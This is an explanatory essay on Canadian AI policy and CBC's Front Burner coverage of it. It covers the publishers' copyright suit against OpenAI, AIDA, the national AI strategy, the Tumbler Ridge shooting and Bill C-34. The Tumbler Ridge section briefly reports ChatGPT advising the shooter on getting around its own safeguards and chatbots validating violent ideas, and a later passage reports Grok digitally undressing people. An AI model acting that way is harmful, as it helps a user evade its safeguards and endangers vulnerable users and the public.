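The publishers allege that OpenAI copied their journalism without permission to train its models. *Canadian News Media Companies v OpenAI (Jurisdiction Motion)* lists their claims that the company infringed copyright, got around technical barriers to copying, broke the websites' terms of use and unjustly enriched itself. OpenAI has said publicly that training on publicly available material is fair use. In court, it first argued that the case belonged in the United States. The Canadian Press' *News publishers’ copyright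 lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead in Ontario* (2025) reported OpenAI's argument that it has no location in Ontario, does no business there, and did the copying and training elsewhere.

The Ontario Superior Court rejected that argument in November 2025 and let the case proceed against six OpenAI companies. The province's Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal on 13 November 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026). No court has yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law. The lower court also left open whether Canada's Copyright Act covers the alleged copying at all, as the copyright lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) pointed out. That gap could prove serious, because eleven days after the appeal ruling the Federal Court struck out a similar suit by authors against Meta on the grounds that the training had happened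 in the United States, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026).

There is no known *Front Burner* episode about the suit. The show covered the American competition case against Google on 27 November 2024, just before the publishers filed the suit, but its episodes over the next five weeks did not cover CBC's own case. CBC's published description of the Hao interview, which took place when the suit was eight months old, doesn't mention it either. The presenter may have disclosed the suit on air.

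CBC stands to gain if OpenAI loses the lawsuit, and it also pays the people who choose *Front Burner*'s guests and write its questions. This is a conflict of interest even if nobody at the show thinks about the lawsuit. It is not evidence of bias, and the show was asking hard questions about OpenAI a year before CBC sued. But someone hearing Hao accuse the company of exploiting other people's work would have good reason to want to know that CBC was making a related accusation in court. Torstar and three other publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026, but The Canadian Press' *News publishers launch copyright suit against AI company Anthropic in Ontario* (2026) did not list CBC among them.

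*Front Burner* has discussed CBC's financial interests before. In January 2023, Poisson interviewed Michael Geist about the news-payment bill, which stood to bring money to CBC. According to Geist, they discussed CBC's inclusion in the scheme and his objections to paying for links. In October 2025, the show interviewed CBC's president, Marie-Philippe Bouchard, about what the public broadcaster needed to change.

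## What has the show asked about Canadian AI regulation?

Canada has no law that covers AI in general. It came closest with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which the Liberal government tabled in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, a privacy bill. There is no known *Front Burner* episode about AIDA. The show has mostly discussed regulation in episodes about other stories. In June 2026, Poisson interviewed the minister responsible for AI.

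### The law that died in committee

AIDA would have required companies that designed, sold or ran a "high-impact" AI system to identify and reduce the risks of harm and biased results, check that their precautions worked, keep records and publish a plain-language description of the system. They would also have had to notify the minister if the system caused serious harm or seemed likely to. Fines for breaking these rules would have gone up to $10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue, whichever was greater.

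The bill left the definition of high-impact systems to regulations the government would write later, and critics objected from the start that Parliament was voting on a law with much of its substance missing. Berkman Klein Center's *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 139* (2022) noted both that complaint and the view that regulation was long overdue. In late 2023 the government proposed naming some high-impact uses, including hiring and health care, and adding duties for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. Critics also objected that the industry minister would have enforced the law against an industry he was supposed to promote. Nearly 60 organisations, companies and academics asked the government to split C-27 in two, according to the podcast episode *Andrew Clement on Calls to Separate Privacy Reform and Artificial Intelligence Regulation*.

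A House of Commons committee was still working on C-27 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament on 6 January 2025. This ended the session and cancelled its unfinished bills, including C-27.

The committee was studying AIDA in late 2023 and early 2024, but *Front Burner*'s listings for mid-November through December and for February include no episode about it. There may be one outside those dates. Another Canadian podcast covered the bill in *Ctrl+Alt+Regulate*, an episode that also covered immigration.

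### Deepfakes and elections

On 20 February 2024, *Front Burner* invited the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus to discuss Sora, a new OpenAI tool for making realistic videos from written prompts. The episode description lists possible effects on animation, video games, democracy and deepfakes. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered media that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not.

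Eight days later, *Front Burner* covered Bill C-63, the Online Harms Act, which the government had just tabled. The Liberals had promised such a bill within 100 days of their re-election in 2021. The guest was CBC reporter Raffy Boudjikanian. In its notes, the show asked whether the government had learned from an earlier plan that critics called a censorship risk, and whether the new bill would make the internet safer for children.

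The notes don't mention AI, but C-63 would have given platforms 24 hours to take down intimate images shared without consent, including sexual deepfakes. It would not have covered most political fakes. A convincing video of a party leader confessing to a crime, for example, would have been covered only if it also did something like incite violence. The bill died in the same prorogation as AIDA, as Geist later recalled.

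Canada held a federal election in spring 2025. On 24 March the show interviewed Taylor Owen, a McGill University professor who studies how information spreads online. CBC's *An election in a polluted media environment* (2025) described Canada's online media as more vulnerable to manipulation than ever. It blamed social media and declining trust in journalism and did not mention AI. That emphasis is reasonable, since false claims can spread without AI, but it means the known episodes gave little separate attention to AI's part in a Canadian election.

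### The 30-day sprint

After Mark Carney's Liberals won the election, Carney made Evan Solomon the country's first AI minister. The government decided not to bring back AIDA, and Solomon promised regulation that would be "light, tight, right". Some people mocked the way he talked. In *Evan Almighty*, an episode of the media podcast *Canadaland*, Brown set out to decipher the minister's jargon and asked whether Solomon was a chatbot.

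That autumn Solomon announced a "30-day sprint" of consultation to settle a national AI strategy. On 14 October 2025, during the sprint, Murad Hemmadi of *The Logic* assessed the industry and the government's plans on *Front Burner*. CBC said the sprint was meant to boost the economy, and asked what it could mean for jobs, society and the environment.

After the short consultation sprint, people expected the strategy before the end of 2025, according to Geist (2025), in *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 249*. The government had appointed a 28-person expert board to advise it. In February 2026, the government "quietly released" a summary of what it had heard, according to Geist (2026), in *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 258*. The strategy appeared in June, seven months after the consultation closed. By then, a mass shooting had changed the argument about regulation.

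### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. It soon came out that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June for describing scenarios involving gun violence. Employees had debated telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but the company did not. She opened a second account and kept using the chatbot.

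Guest host Jason Markusoff spoke to Maggie Harrison Dupré of *Futurism* on the 26 February episode of *Front Burner*. OpenAI's head of policy for the United States and Canada, Chan Park, had met Solomon that week, but according to the show's notes, nobody outside the company still knew what Van Rootselaar had written, what ChatGPT had replied or why OpenAI had kept quiet. The government was describing regulation as "an option, but not an inevitable one". Markusoff and Harrison Dupré discussed how chatbots can validate violent ideas, and why more people weren't demanding regulation.

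AIDA would probably not have helped, because it dealt with harm caused by AI systems and had no rule about reporting a dangerous user to police.

OpenAI has since said it judged the threat to be below its threshold for notifying police. In the spring, Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not done so. Any company in this position needs some threshold, because many people write violent fiction with ChatGPT, and reporting them all would overwhelm the police and expose innocent people's private conversations. But this account had already gone to human reviewers. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, reported the plaintiffs' allegation that two of the reviewers believed the threat was credible and recommended contacting Canadian authorities.

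Mediation between OpenAI and the victims failed. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said the company had walked away and called that disgraceful (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province filed its own suit in California on 21 September, arguing that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). That will be hard to prove, because it depends on what the police would have done with eight months' warning.

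By November OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits and had asked the judge to dismiss them all. It argues that it had no duty to warn police, and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots as it does books and video games. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California precedent that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He says ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. The comparison is weak because most people use ChatGPT for other things, but it is stronger if trained staff did assess this user and reach a conclusion about her.

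The first question in the February show notes was what Van Rootselaar and ChatGPT said to each other, and it may soon have an answer. Articles in *Mother Jones* that autumn described some of the exchanges, including advice from ChatGPT on getting around its own safeguards. On 3 December a federal judge ordered that the logs be released on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She called the chatbot's replies to someone who had identified herself as a struggling minor "a central issue" in the cases. British Columbia's privacy commissioner also ordered OpenAI to produce documents, but the company went to court to contest the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

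### Poisson's interview with Evan Solomon

Carney announced the national strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026. Solomon, a CBC political host until 2015, spoke to Poisson about safety and job losses for the next day's episode. CBC noted that much of the country felt uneasy about AI. Two days earlier, the show had interviewed Manitoba's premier, Wab Kinew, partly about the need for stronger technology regulation. In May, Tristan Harris had argued against leaving the industry unregulated.

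The safety promises Solomon had to defend were not yet law. AI for All is a policy document that placed no new duties on AI companies. The Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) listed protecting Canadians and democracy as the first of six "pillars". The government planned to do this through new privacy and online safety laws, more secure government systems and stronger "national AI safety capabilities". In his launch speech, the Prime Minister of Canada said strengthening those capabilities meant expanding the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which would evaluate models and track emerging risks. He did not say that companies would have to submit their models to the institute or wait for its approval.

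Carney was fairly frank about the dangers of AI. He mentioned deepfakes, unsafe chatbots, disinformation and threats to privacy, and warned that other countries could use Canada's dependence on foreign computing against it. He credited Hinton and Bengio with helping to invent modern AI, but didn't mention their warnings about losing control of it.

Most of the money in the speech was for growth. Carney announced $700 million more to help smaller companies pay for computing power, $500 million to spread AI use in the regions, and $500 million to invest in promising AI firms. The three national research institutes would get nearly $350 million, and health care projects would get $200 million. The total was about $2.25 billion, and he gave no figure for the Safety Institute.

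His job figures also covered only gains. He said the strategy could lead to 250,000 AI-related jobs in five years, and that the government would create more than 90,000 job opportunities for young people. Solomon later explained both numbers in BetaKit's *Q&A*. The 250,000 figure came from modelling based on figures from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and assumed rates of AI adoption that he considered "very attainable". The youth jobs included paid placements in small and medium-sized businesses.

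None of this shows how many jobs AI might eliminate. Canada could gain 250,000 AI-related jobs and still lose more than that in offices and call centres. The government wants the share of businesses using AI to rise from 12 per cent to 60 per cent by 2034, and some of the productivity gains it hopes for could come from companies needing fewer people. More productive companies can also grow and hire, so the net effect on jobs is uncertain. Carney gave no estimate of it in his speech, and he mainly offered training to workers whose jobs change or disappear.

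*BetaKit* asked Solomon why a government should promote one particular technology. He compared AI to rural broadband, pencils in schools and the CBC, all of which governments had paid for so that everyone could have them. This is a good argument for access but a less convincing defence of an adoption target, since a broadband programme gives a business a connection and lets the business decide how to use it.

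He was more cautious about the investment fund. Asked whether the government should be picking winners, he said Canadian companies often struggled to find a lead investor and the government could fill that role. But he said it had to be careful with taxpayers' money and had not settled the fund's structure. The computing subsidy covered half the bill at foreign providers and 67 per cent at Canadian ones. He said the previous government had designed it and that he would make it favour Canadian firms more.

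*BetaKit* also raised the US government's recent demand that Anthropic restrict foreign access to its two most powerful models. The demand came shortly after Canada had obtained access, and the US government later relented. Solomon said Canada needed alternatives of its own, such as those from the Toronto company Cohere. The incident also showed that any Canadian safety law would have limited reach. Parliament can set conditions for selling a model in Canada, but the leading developers are based elsewhere and answer first to other governments.

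### The bills that followed

According to the notes to another interview with Solomon, *Canada's AI minister to Big Tech*, AI for All offered "little about how it will govern the technology". The notes presented two new bills as the government's attempt to answer that concern: Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, and Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. The government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June, five days after Solomon's *Front Burner* interview.

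C-36, which the government has tabled, would update privacy law for businesses and give a new regulator power to enforce it. The case of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows why enforcement matters. Users had it digitally undress people in photographs. Canada's privacy commissioner found that the companies involved had broken privacy law, but said he was powerless to stop them. Critics think having one regulator oversee both privacy and social media would give the government too much power. Solomon told *BetaKit* that Canada needed a new social media regulator anyway, so it was more efficient to put a separate privacy commissioner inside it. The existing commissioner would continue to oversee the government, and had welcomed the bill's treatment of privacy as a fundamental right. The bill's progress since the summer is not confirmed.

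Two other bills deal with deepfakes directly. Solomon said the Protecting Victims Act would make it illegal to share sexualised images of people without their consent, and that the Strong and Free Elections Act would protect elections from deepfakes. If the second bill works as he described, it would cover the political deepfakes that C-63 left out. It is also not confirmed whether either bill has passed.

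C-34 is the government's third attempt at online harms legislation and, unlike C-63, it covers chatbots. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* says chatbots sometimes reinforce harmful behaviour, much the same concern Harrison Dupré discussed on *Front Burner* in February. The bill would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and prepare crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to FIPA's *Ottawa moves to bar kids under 16 from social media*. It would also bar chatbots from posing as humans, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026).

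Most of the argument has been about a different part of the bill, a ban on social media accounts for children under 16. A platform could get an exemption once the new Digital Safety Commission approved its safety plan, but the ban might begin before the commission was ready. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) cites a Conservative MP who said the government estimated that setting up the commission would take 12 to 18 months or more. In the meantime, millions of adults might have to prove their age to platforms that later received exemptions. *Front Burner* covered a similar dispute in February 2024, when the journalist Sam Cole discussed a bill to require age checks on pornography sites.

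Solomon answered that no system would be perfect and that platforms could check ages without collecting sensitive information. He compared the bill to car safety, where governments demanded better design and did not ban cars. The comparison fits the exemption well enough, but it does not fit a ban that takes effect before anyone has inspected the design. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, told MPs to delay the ban until the commission could review safety plans. Schuler reported in *OpenMedia to CHPC* that the digital rights group OpenMedia asked MPs to rethink the age checks and make the commission more independent.

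Marc Miller, the minister sponsoring C-34, cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill before the Commons heritage committee. The age limit would not have affected Van Rootselaar's use of ChatGPT, because she was over 16 and the limit applies to social media. The crisis protocols are much more relevant, but their value would depend on when they required a company to involve someone from outside. On 5 December 2026 the committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Miller says he is open to changes, though the Liberals have a majority and can reject any they oppose.
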